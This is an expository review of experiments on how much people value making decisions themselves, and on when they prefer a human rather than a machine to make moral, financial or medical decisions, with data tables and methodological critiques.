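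Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, made mistaken beliefs a less likely explanation for keeping control. Their participants could make simple choices themselves or delegate them to an advisor. According to *The preference for choice* (2016), a blog post about a draft of the study, participants had plenty of practice, a 50% chance of choosing correctly on every trial, and complete information about the advisors. They still kept more decisions than would have maximized their earnings. When asked how well they had delegated, participants gave surprisingly accurate answers, which suggests that at least some of them knew they were giving up money. The samples were tiny, at 26 and 25 people according to *Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein, and Sharot* (2017), a summary of the same draft.

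### Paying to choose, and paying not to

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) did not need to measure beliefs about the other person. They asked people to choose between two options that those people liked equally. When a person doesn't mind which option she gets, nobody can choose badly for her, so she has no practical reason to keep the choice.

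The researchers used gambles to find two such options. The first always offered a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The second offered even odds of 600 points or a larger prize, which changed over ten rounds. If someone preferred the first gamble when the prize was 2,200 and the second when it was 2,300, she would value the two equally at some prize in between, and further rounds narrowed the range. The researchers then showed her the two matched gambles and asked whether she would pay various prices to choose between them herself. Sometimes they offered her a bonus for choosing, to see whether she would give up money to avoid choosing. If she did not choose, another participant, who received a fixed fee and had no stake in the outcome, chose for her.

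The experiment ran online with 1,422 people, and then again with students in a Swiss laboratory. In a later version, a coin toss replaced the other participant.

| Who chooses if the participant does not | Average price paid to choose | Would pay to choose | Would pay nothing either way | Would pay not to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person (online) | 67 points | 54% | 19% | 27% |
| Another person (laboratory) | 43 points | 46% | 32% | 23% |
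| A coin toss (online) | 33 points | 47% | 22% | 31% |

The 67 points are 5% of what the first gamble was worth on average. Bartling and Owens found larger premiums, and Freundt and colleagues attribute the difference to having removed more of the other motives. They also checked that people were indifferent between the two gambles. Those who ended up choosing for themselves split 49.3% to 50.7%. The premium was about the same among the half of participants whose earlier choices had been most consistent, and it was unrelated to how much people said they trusted others.

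A small average can result from strong but opposite preferences. About half of these participants wanted to choose and would pay 184 points on average to do so, or 14% of the gamble's value. About a quarter wanted someone else to choose and would pay 119 points, or 9%. Some of the second group may have liked leaving the matter to chance, treating the stranger's choice as random, and some of the first group may have disliked that. Freundt and colleagues could not distinguish these motives from a preference for choosing itself.

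People might be most eager to hand over a choice when every option is bad, because they can then avoid blame from others and from themselves. The evidence on losses is mixed. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, found that having a choice made people more satisfied with financial gains but did not affect their satisfaction with losses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that people kept too many decisions even when they faced possible losses. These findings are compatible, because people can insist on making a choice without being more satisfied for having made it. Neither experiment involved anything worse than losing money.

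People's answers to questionnaires about control and freedom poorly predicted what they would pay for the right to decide. Freundt and colleagues compared each person's price with their answers to five standard questionnaires, on subjects such as how much they like to be in control and how free they feel, and found no significant relationship. Owens and colleagues had also found little connection between what people would pay and their answers to a questionnaire on the desire for control.

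### Freedom, power or being left alone

A decision right can affect a person in several ways at once. Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguish freedom, power and interference by whose preferences shape whose outcomes. A person has freedom when her preferences shape her own outcome, has power when they shape someone else's, and experiences interference when someone else's preferences shape hers.

Their measure of influence comes from information theory, and it adds up the following quantity over every combination of a preference and an outcome:

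P(preference and outcome) × log₂ [P(outcome given preference) / P(outcome)].

Suppose a woman will receive one of two cards, A or B, and is equally likely to prefer either. If she chooses, the probability of A is 1 when she prefers A and ½ overall, so her freedom is log₂(1 / ½) = 1. If a coin decides, the probability of A is ½ whatever she prefers, so her freedom is log₂(½ / ½) = 0. There is also no interference, because the coin has no preferences. If a stranger with his own favorite card decides, her freedom is again 0, but the interference is 1.

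In their experiment, 244 students in Cologne played a card game in pairs. One player in each pair could bid for the right to pick a card, and the computer drew a price at random. If her bid was at least as high as the price, she paid that price and got the right, so her best bid was what the right was worth to her. In a typical round, her preferred card paid her 75 points and the other card 25. If she won the right, she could take the 75 points. If she lost, her partner picked the card that was better for him, which was also her preferred card half the time, so losing was worth 50 points on average. Someone who neither liked nor disliked risk should therefore have bid the difference, 25 points.

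Many people bid more, partly because winning removed the risk of getting the bad card. Neri and Rommeswinkel corrected for this by having each person choose between guaranteed payments and similar gambles that involved no other player. Even then, people bid about 10 points too much, a fifth of the difference between the good card and the bad one.

The researchers then varied what a winning bid would buy. Bids did not differ significantly between rounds in which the winner's choice affected her partner's earnings and rounds in which it did not, so people did not seem to be paying for power. In a separate version, the winner had only one card to pick, and it automatically gave her the higher payment. Winning no longer gave her any choice or power, but it still kept her partner from deciding what she earned. People overbid by about as much as before. Dislike of interference best explained the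 behavior of 56% to 77% of the bidders, depending on the version and the statistical model.

On this evidence, people buy the right to decide mainly to keep others from deciding for them, and care little about making the choice themselves. Neri and Rommeswinkel concede a weakness in the evidence. Every version of the game involved possible interference, so they could estimate how much people disliked it only by comparing the auction with the separate questions about gambles. Anything else that raised bids in the auction, such as a wish to beat the other player, would also have counted as dislike of interference.

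Meemann reached a somewhat different conclusion from a two-stage experiment in *On the economic value of decision rights*. People who valued decision rights more also tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination, and a wish to avoid interference mattered only when the decision concerned losses. The premium also depended on the stakes and the risk. Together, the two studies do not settle whether people value making a choice or only dislike having someone else make it.

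Lübbecke and Schnedler (2020), in *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, propose another motive, the wish to be the author of one's own result. This could explain both why people resist handing decisions over to other people and why they accept a good statistical model once they can make some small change to its forecasts. Even a person who moves a forecast by only one percentile can regard the result as partly hers. If this is the motive, it would apply equally to human and machine helpers.

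### Putting a machine in the other player's place

In nearly all of these games, the participant pays a premium to make the decision herself instead of leaving it to another person. A human decides either way, so the premium cannot reflect a preference for human authority. It measures how much she values her own control, which should also make her reluctant to hand the decision to a machine.

Human authority should show up as an extra charge against the machine, like the 3 further points that the driver required of her navigation system. The calculation is slightly more complicated if people also dislike being subject to another person's wishes. Call the value of deciding for oneself c, the added cost of another person's interference i, and the value of having a human decide rather than a machine h. Then

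price of keeping the decision from a person = c + i,

price of keeping it from a machine = c + h,

and the second price minus the first is h − i. Equal prices are what one would expect if people cared only about own control, although h and i could also both be positive and cancel out.

The coin toss in Freundt and colleagues' experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. People paid 67 points to keep the choice from a person and 33, about half as much, to keep it from the coin, so h − i is −34 points. The most consistent participants paid an average of 76 points against a person and only 15 against the coin, and the 15 could be due to chance. This fits Neri and Rommeswinkel's account well, because a coin takes away a person's choice without subjecting her to anyone's preferences. It doesn't prove that h is zero, since people may care a little about having a human decide and care more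 about not being subject to a stranger's preferences.

The comparison has flaws. The researchers ran the coin version more than a year after the others, with 195 usable participants, instead of randomly assigning people to versions. Some participants may also have felt that they gave up nothing by letting a coin decide, since they had chosen to toss it. And people sometimes place more than a small value on deciding for themselves even when the alternative is a random device. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, participants exaggerated their abilities to depend on themselves rather than on a random draw. They may have cared more because their own performance was at stake, whereas choosing between two equally attractive gambles takes no skill.

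Trust games support the same conclusion as the coin toss. In these games a participant can take a safe payment or let someone else determine what both of them earn. Neri and Rommeswinkel describe an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which people demanded an additional premium when another person, rather than a randomizing device, would decide. The usual explanation is that people hate betrayal, which a device cannot commit. In a later experiment, Butler and Miller found a larger premium when the other player could act on purpose than when a device set the outcome. Acting on purpose meant choosing freely, knowing the consequences and caring about them.

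An AI system falls somewhere between a coin and a person. Unlike a coin, it can be skilled and can favor some outcomes over others. If people think it has its own goals or carries out the wishes of the company that built it, they may see its decisions as interference and demand as much money to give up a decision to it as they would to a person. They may accept its decisions more readily than a stranger's if they think of it as an elaborate calculator. We cannot tell from the games with coins which view people take.

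In the forecasting experiments, which used real statistical models, people also gave up their own forecasts more readily to a model than to another participant. Sele and Chugunova's participants could not choose to rely on themselves, so keeping control played little part in their choice, and most preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human.

However, the humans in all these experiments were anonymous, and most had no duty to the person whose earnings they affected. People who chose a machine over a stranger might still want a human in charge if that human is trained, can explain the decision and must answer for it. The sums were also small, with an average premium of about 0.2 Swiss francs in the Swiss laboratory.

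Participants also gave up only one decision at a time and kept all their other choices. Freundt and colleagues point out that people may value control, like other goods, less the more of it they have. If so, their experiment measures what one additional choice is worth to someone who already makes many every day. A person about to lose most of her remaining choices might ask for far more than 5%.

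## Moral decisions made by machines

In the forecasting experiments and the games, people risked small sums on test scores or gambles, and many were content to let a machine decide. People are much less willing to do so when the decision could kill someone, keep them in prison or deny them a medicine.

It is harder to separate doubt about the machine from a wish for human authority in moral decisions than in forecasting, because people disagree about what makes a moral decision good. Even knowing the outcome would not settle whether a doctor should risk a child's life to save the child from paralysis. A machine can therefore perform as well as the doctor by one person's moral standards and worse by another's.

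### Life-and-death decisions

The best-known evidence comes from nine studies by Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In most of them, people recruited online in the United States and Canada read about a decision that either a human or a machine would make. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that this decision-maker was appropriate, that it should decide, and that nobody should forbid it from deciding. The average of the three ratings measures how permissible they found it for that decision-maker to decide.

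In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy named Jason, who will probably be paralyzed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. The other stories are about a car's choices in a crash, a prisoner's parole and a drone strike on a suspected terrorist.

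| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, and the boy dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, and the boy recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, average of a success and a failure | 3.53 | 1.90 |

People rated the machine lower than the human every time, even when its decision turned out well. In the study that included both a successful and a failed drone strike, success raised the ratings, but the gap between the human's and the machine's ratings did not change significantly.

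Bigman and Gray specified the outcomes because people might otherwise have assumed that the machine would decide worse, but this removes only some of the doubt. One good result is weak evidence of how a decision-maker performs in general, especially when the boy had a 95% chance of surviving the operation, whoever ordered it. A participant could be glad that Jason recovered and still not trust HealthComp with other patients.

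Another study is a better test because it gave people success rates. It asked 201 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Some read that the doctor and HealthComp both had a success rate of 75%, and only 7% of them chose the machine. Others read that the doctor's rate was 75% and the machine's was 95%, and 72% of them chose the machine. If people believed these figures, nearly everyone preferred a human in a tie, but about two thirds would have given up less than 20 percentage points of success to have one. The 28% who did not choose the better machine either would have given up more or did not believe it was that good. Bigman and Gray cite a similar effect of expertise in work by Kramer and colleagues.

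The effect disappeared when participants rated one decision-maker without seeing the other. HealthComp's ratings were no higher at a 95% success rate than at 75%, and the doctor's ratings did not rise significantly with his success rate either. People seem to have made little use of the success rate when they had nothing to compare it with. Bigman and Gray take HealthComp's result as a sign of how stubborn the aversion is, but it is weak evidence about machines in particular.

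When offered three ways to decide about the surgery, 64 out of 100 people chose the doctor advised by the machine, HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose HealthComp alone. This could reflect a wish for human authority, but it could also reflect a belief that a doctor with a machine's advice decides better than either does alone.

### A mind that can think and feel

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because machines seem to lack a complete mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. In the parole study, people gave the committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and the computer 2.73. They gave the committee 3.70 for experience and the computer 1.20, close to the lowest possible score.

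The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in permissibility was associated with these ratings of agency and experience. For parole, agency accounted for about half of the gap and experience for about a tenth, leaving 40% unexplained by either. In the failed drone strike, experience accounted for about two thirds. In the successful surgery, agency accounted for nearly all of the gap, and experience's contribution could have been due to chance. A decision-maker's ability to feel may therefore matter to people mainly when a decision has gone badly, although the stories also differed in other ways. The stories with bad outcomes described the machine as lacking compassion, but the aversion remained when the researchers repeated the drone study without that description.

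This kind of analysis cannot show that the ratings of mind caused the objection. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding on parole may give it low ratings for everything. The study with two outcomes provides weak evidence of this. Participants attributed more mind to the decision-maker after a successful missile strike than after a failed one, although the outcome of a strike is no evidence about whether an officer can feel pain.

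A stronger test is to directly change how much of a mind people perceive in the machine. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to HealthComp describe itself, either in a flat voice as a system without emotions or in an expressive voice as one that could feel. The expressive version raised its score for experience from 1.14 to only 1.95 and did not make its authority significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that people also found a machine with feelings eerie.

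Making a machine seem better at thinking may help more. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played games with bots whose apparent agency and experience varied. They trusted bots more when the bots seemed more capable of thought, and treated them more generously when they seemed more capable of feeling. This suggests that a better machine could meet the part of the objection that concerns thinking. The part about feeling is harder to classify. A record of good decisions should reassure people who want feeling because they expect it to improve decisions, but no record would reassure people who think that only a being who can suffer has the standing to decide about suffering.

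### Decisions that weigh only consequences

Bigman and Gray did not compare any of their stories, including the surgery one, with an ordinary, non-moral decision, so they could not show that people objected because the decisions were moral. Dietvorst and Bartels added that comparison. They propose that people expect algorithms to maximize, which means choosing the action that scores best on some measured outcome and ignoring everything else. A maximizer will break a promise if doing so produces a slightly better result. Many people think some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, so they would object to a maximizer making moral decisions but not to one picking the fastest route home.

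Participants expected algorithms to maximize more than human employees would in all seven health insurance decisions they considered, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Another group imagined that their insurer was about to replace an employee with an algorithm, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to switch to a competitor. The average was 1.81 when the algorithm would choose who received advertisements and 3.38 when it would decide whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People objected more strongly to the algorithm when they connected the decision with their own moral values, and when they found maximizing less acceptable in that decision.

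In two further studies, participants learned that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. They then rated which they would prefer for six decisions, from sending out store flyers to choosing which of two groups a helicopter should rescue from a flood. A rating of 1 meant considering only the person, and 7 meant considering only the algorithm. In the first study, the average was about 4.4 for the least morally charged decision, slightly in favor of the algorithm, and 3.1 for the most charged. Moral conviction still predicted a preference for the person after the researchers accounted for how important people thought the decision was, so importance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

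That looks like a premium on human authority, since the stated performance was equal, but it isn't clear what an "accurate" choice between two groups of flood victims would be. A participant could accept that the algorithm is accurate at saving the most years of life and still think it chooses wrongly, because she believes everyone has an equal claim to rescue. She would then be objecting to the quality of the decision, judged by her own standards.

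The last study tested whether people would also object to a human who maximizes. Some participants read that a new employee would decide which medicines to cover, and others read that an algorithm would. In half the cases, the company would train the decision-maker to maximize concrete measures of outcomes. The table shows how likely people were to switch insurers, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who decides | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize |
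|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The gap between employee and algorithm shrank by about half, from 0.81 to 0.42, once both maximized, because people thought worse of the employee. The remaining gap could reflect a preference for humans, or a belief that even a trained employee would refuse to do something outrageous. Participants may also have suspected that an insurer's "measures of outcomes" included its profits, in which case they would be objecting to the company's goals rather than to maximizing.

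A machine that was merely better at maximizing would strengthen this objection. One that followed moral rules might answer it, but Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that anyone can build those rules into a maximizing algorithm, because the rules are many, they conflict, and people rank them differently from case to case.

### Freedom to depart from a rule

Perhaps people want a decision-maker who can look at a particular case and set the rule aside. Two laboratory experiments, each with 90 students, tested this with a dispute about pay. Some students, the workers, spent eight minutes moving sliders on a screen and earned 10 cents for each one they placed correctly. The computer paired the workers, doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair, and put both workers' earnings into a shared pot. Before the work began, other students, the deciders, had each proposed one of six rules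 for dividing such a pot, and the computer had drawn one of their proposals, but the workers did not know which.

A worker could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply the rule to her pair. In the first experiment, the options were an algorithm that always followed the rule and a human who could replace it with another of the six rules after seeing what each worker had earned. Of the 60 workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% for the algorithm and 27% for neither.

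In the second experiment, the human could still change the rule, but he would lose his whole fee of 10 euros if he did. Only 14% of the 58 workers now paid for the human, while 19% paid for the algorithm and 67% did not pay at all. Most workers were therefore unwilling to pay even 10 cents to have a human apply the rule, although a typical worker earned about 2.40 euros from the sliders. The workers who paid for the human in the first experiment were paying for his discretion.

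Workers gained little from human discretion, since only four of the 20 deciders who could freely change the rule did so, and only one of the 15 who would lose their fee. All five went back to the rule they had originally proposed, so they may have been following their own preference rather than responding to the pair they were deciding for. Some workers may also have hoped that a human would take pity on them. Those whose pay would be decided by a human who could freely change the rule placed 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 among those under the algorithm, though workers had partly chosen their own group. A worker who expects to do badly may prefer a human in order to protect her earnings, whatever she thinks about who has the right to decide.

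The researchers compared a rigid algorithm with a free human and with a nearly rigid human, but they did not test an algorithm with discretion. If people would also pay for discretion in an algorithm, a more flexible machine could fully meet the objection. If they would not, they want only humans to have discretion, and the premium for human authority is larger than the second experiment suggests. The participants came from a technical university, and people less comfortable with technology might prefer even a rigid human to a rigid algorithm.

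### When a human lacks the same quality

Each of these explanations is based on a quality that people usually see in humans but not in machines, and each predicts that people will also object to a human who lacks it. The experiments support all three predictions. People supported an employee less when he had been trained to maximize, and workers stopped paying for a human who could hardly use his discretion. Bigman and Gray also described a human officer to 485 people as either high or low in the capacities to think and to feel. Participants rated his authority to order a drone strike as less acceptable when he was low in thinking (2.71, compared with 3.27) or in feeling (2.76, compared with 3.24).

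Much of the apparent preference for humans is therefore a preference for qualities that a machine might one day have, or at least appear to have. But some of the preference remained. People still found the maximizing employee more acceptable than the maximizing algorithm, and the officer who was poor at thinking scored well above the 1.90 that the computer received in the similar two-outcome study, although different people rated the officer and the computer. The preference disappeared only when the decision was about a few euros.

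In experiments about allocating scarce resources, people thought AI was more capable of impartiality than humans but still preferred a human to decide. This preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias.

Each explanation implies that people want something different from a machine. A program that never lied and never sacrificed one person for another might satisfy someone who objects to weighing only consequences. It would disappoint someone who wants rules bent for unusual cases, and it might still seem mindless. The explanations overlap somewhat, because Dietvorst and Bartels think that people dislike maximizing partly for its rigidity. A maximizer pursues one fixed goal in every case, while people choose what matters most according to the details. No experiment described here varied mind, maximizing and discretion together, so their relative importance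 is unknown.

### Passing a moral decision to someone else

In most of these studies, participants judged a decision that somebody else would make. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) instead gave people a task that affected a third party and let them delegate it. People were reluctant to delegate to a machine, and observers were critical of those who did. Hüholt and Szech (2026) report in *Trusting machines with morality* that these observers rewarded choosing a machine less than choosing a human.

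Gogoll and Uhl tested whether people thought the machine less useful or trusted it less, and neither explained the pattern. A survey after the experiment did not support their other explanations either. They concluded that people may have an aversion to machines in moral matters as such, which would be a premium in the strict sense. They reached this conclusion by elimination, so it is weaker if they missed an explanation, and perceived mind, maximizing and discretion are all plausible candidates.

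*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a later experiment, complicates the finding about observers. People could again delegate a task that determined someone else's payment, either to another player or to an algorithm, and participants could later reward or punish those who delegated. The choice of delegate made no difference when things went well, but when things went badly, people who had chosen the algorithm were punished less than those who had chosen a person. Anyone worried about blame would therefore have a reason to prefer the machine.

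Hüholt and Szech found that people do prefer it when they have to make an unpleasant choice themselves. Their two experiments, with 5,639 participants in all, involved a choice between two donations. The default was 5 dollars for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria, and the alternative was 7 dollars for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both reduce the risk of death among children under five. The researchers paid one donation in ten, except in a purely hypothetical version. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them. People who delegated never learned which charity received the money.

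Participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI rather than a person. This held whether they were deciding which donation to make or which one to cancel. Neither delegate left the participant in control, so a preference for human authority should have produced the opposite result. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, so evidence that it performed better cannot explain the result.

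Hüholt and Szech's explanation is that people wanted to be rid of the responsibility and that an AI made this easier. Participants gave AI higher ratings for its ability to make moral decisions when they could delegate to it, particularly when real money was at stake. They seem to have persuaded themselves that the AI was good at these decisions because this gave them an excuse to delegate. If so, people's beliefs about how well an AI performs depend partly on what they want, and an experimenter who took their ratings at face value would mistake a wish to avoid responsibility for confidence in AI.

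Whether people prefer a human or a machine to decide depends largely on whether they are making the decision or are affected by it. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Freisinger and Schneider about a fictional layoff. People deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than people deciding for others, while those affected by the decision favored a human. In interviews, people said they delegated mainly to be relieved of responsibility. Managers might therefore hand such decisions to machines even though their employees object.

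### Advice from language models

The machines in the 2018 studies were imaginary, and participants knew little about how the machines reached decisions. Language models explain their advice in ordinary prose, so people can judge the reasoning, and they often judge it favorably. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) describes several such results. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) found that people rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, above that of philosophy undergraduates on qualities such as intelligence and trustworthiness, although they could tell which answers came from the AI. Dillion and colleagues, who include Kurt Gray of the 2018 studies, found that people rated advice from the later GPT-4o as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people. They also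 rated it higher than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times.

Those participants did not know in advance where the advice came from. Meincke and colleagues tested how much the source matters by giving 642 people dilemmas from Appiah's column. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. A second group read both Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, labeled by source, and found Appiah's more useful 53.2% of the time. A third group read the same advice without knowing who wrote it, and the figure fell to 46.3%.

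Knowing the source therefore reduced support for the AI by about 7 percentage points. Because the advice was identical, its quality cannot explain that loss, so this is a fairly pure measure of bias against the machine, and the bias is small. The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because the first group said whose advice they wanted, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. That change in the question may have caused some of the drop. In four of the 20 dilemmas, though, people liked the AI less after seeing the advice. In those four, Appiah had given clear instructions while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

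GPT-4 had read one of Appiah's columns and wrote in his style, which may have hidden the utilitarian reasoning that people expect from AI advisers and dislike. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 2025) found that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, meaning more inclined to recommend whatever produces the most well-being overall, and that people distrust advisers who reason this way. These findings agree with Dietvorst and Bartels's account of maximizing, and they suggest that a model could gain trust by giving less utilitarian advice. But people who have not yet read its advice will still expect it to be utilitarian.

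A high rating does not show that people would let the adviser decide, and neither does the weight they gave an algorithm's advice in the forecasting experiments. A reader of The Ethicist sees the whole argument before she acts and can ignore it, whereas someone who hands over her decisions has to accept answers she has not seen, in situations she may not have imagined. The reader also remains responsible for what she does on the column's advice, and Hüholt and Szech's participants may have wanted to escape that responsibility.

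Keeping the final say may also lead to better decisions. Suppose a person resolves 80 of 100 dilemmas well by her own standards, and an AI adviser resolves 90 well by the same standards. If she corrects half of its ten mistakes and otherwise follows its advice, she resolves 95 well. She can therefore be right to keep the final say even if she rates the AI's advice above her own judgment. But if she also rejects five pieces of good advice and decides those cases badly, she is back at 90, no better than the AI alone. The participants who adjusted a statistical model's forecasts did slightly worse than the model alone, because they changed good forecasts as readily as bad ones.

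An experimenter could test whether people would give such an adviser authority by showing them how a language model and a human expert had handled earlier dilemmas, then asking them to commit in advance to following one or the other in their next ten. Meincke and colleagues showed people the advice but did not bind them to it. Hüholt and Szech's participants gave up a real decision but had not seen any of the AI's reasoning.

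## Medical decisions and the wish for a responsible doctor

Patients often rely on judgments they cannot check. A woman who has a breast scan needs a radiologist or a machine to read the image for her. She can refuse treatment afterward, but she does not make the diagnosis in either case, so a preference for the radiologist cannot come from a wish to make the diagnosis herself. The radiologist, unlike the anonymous strangers in the laboratory games, is trained, owes her a duty of care and has to answer for his mistakes.

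### What people would pay for a human doctor

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran a series of experiments on the preference for human over AI providers, in settings from skin cancer screening to heart surgery. In one, participants learned that a human and an AI provider were equally accurate, and the researchers looked for the price difference at which participants had no preference between the two. Participants would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than from the human to the AI. If they believed that the two were equally accurate, the difference is a premium for the human.

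In three other experiments, participants learned how well a human doctor and an alternative had performed in the past. The alternative was another human for some participants and an AI for others. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favored the alternative. When the doctor and the AI had performed equally well, people preferred the doctor. The table shows the average ratings when the AI had performed better.

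| Task | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that every average in the table is above 4, so people preferred the AI whenever it was better. The two teams made different comparisons. Participants preferred a better AI to a worse doctor, but preferred a better doctor to a worse doctor by a wider margin. In terms of the inequality, the premium was positive but smaller than the AI's advantage.

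Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had always meant that being human is one attractive feature of a provider, which enough accuracy or a low enough price can outweigh. In a second commentary, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* (2020), Pezzo and Beckstead note that more than 25 articles had cited the original experiments without mentioning that people preferred the AI when it was better. A few cited them as evidence that people reject even a more accurate AI.

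Longoni and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options with varying features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The options were human or AI providers with an accuracy of 81%, 84% or 87% and a price of $20, $40 or $60. Whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy mattered almost as much, and price mattered far less. However, accuracy varied by only 6 percentage points, and a wider range would probably have given it more weight. Being an AI lowered a provider's score by about 30 units on average, but this effect varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 52. If the effect followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred an AI to a human with the same accuracy and price.

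### The fear of being an exception

Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI tailored care to the individual, when the care was for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

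This worry is mostly doubt about performance. Pezzo and Beckstead point out that a patient who thinks she is unusual may accept that an AI has a better record than her doctor and still not expect it to do better for her. If she believes it is less accurate than he is for people like her, she may choose the doctor even if she has no preference for humans as such.

Such a belief can be correct for some patients but not for all, because patients cannot all be harder cases than the average patient. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cite evidence that the accuracy of skin diagnoses differs between skin tones, so a patient with dark skin has good reason to ask how a system performs on skin like hers.

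The cases where the resistance disappeared also suggest that it was largely doubt. Participants did not object to AI care for other patients, though someone who wanted humans in charge of medicine on principle should object there too. They also accepted an AI that tailored its care, although no human was in charge of it. Their acceptance of an AI that supports a doctor is harder to interpret, because they may have wanted the doctor to have the final say or may have expected the doctor to notice what the AI overlooked.

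### Who answers for the decision

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,027 Danish adults that included responsibility as a feature. In each of 12 rounds, participants read descriptions of three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, and picked the one they liked best or none. The systems varied in six features, which the researchers chose with the help of focus groups.

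The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for how strongly each version of each feature attracted people to a system. They calculated a feature's importance as the gap between the scores of its most and least popular versions, expressed as a percentage of the total of the gaps for all six features.

| Feature | Least popular version | Most popular version | Gap | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
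| Responsibility | The system is responsible (−1.90) | A doctor is responsible (1.90) | 3.80 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None available (−0.84) | As good as a doctor's (1.11) | 1.94 | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Not tested for bias (−0.60) | Tested for bias (0.60) | 1.20 | 14.8% |
| Performance | As good as a doctor (−0.32) | Significantly better than a doctor (0.27) | 0.59 | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Treatment (−0.12) | Diagnosis (0.12) | 0.25 | 3.0% |
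| Severity of disease | Mild and severe (−0.06) | Mild only (0.06) | 0.12 | 1.5% |

The gaps add up to 7.90, so the importance of responsibility should be 3.80 / 7.90, or 48%. The published figure is slightly lower, probably because the software calculates the percentages for each person before averaging them.

These scores can be added to compare systems on both features at once. A system that only matches doctors but leaves a doctor responsible scores 1.90 − 0.32 = 1.58. A system that is significantly better than doctors but is itself responsible scores 0.27 − 1.90 = −1.63. The average respondent would therefore give up the largest improvement on offer to keep a doctor responsible.

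It is unclear how strong this preference is, because "significantly better" might mean 2 percentage points or 20. A feature's measured importance also depends on the range of options people are shown. None of the systems was worse than a doctor, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse ones would probably have made performance matter more.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by responsibility. A responsible doctor might make the decision himself, check the machine's work, or be the person a patient can blame and sue if something goes wrong. Respondents who wanted him to check the work were seeking better performance, while those who wanted someone to blame were seeking accountability. A hospital or manufacturer could perhaps provide that accountability, but the survey did not offer that option. Many respondents may have taken a "responsible" machine to mean that nobody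 was responsible.

*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the survey for Singapore, where 596 people completed it in 2023. Responsibility was again the most important factor, at 31.5%, but only slightly ahead of explanation, at 27.7%. Performance scored about 9%. The low weight on performance is therefore not unique to Denmark, but the Singapore survey also left out systems that were worse than a doctor.

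Bracic and colleagues included them in a conjoint experiment with 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph, and chose between pairs of clinic visits. They were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, an equally good one raised that likelihood by 19.1 points, one as good as a specialist by 24.8, and one better than a specialist by 32.5. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, added 11.1 points.

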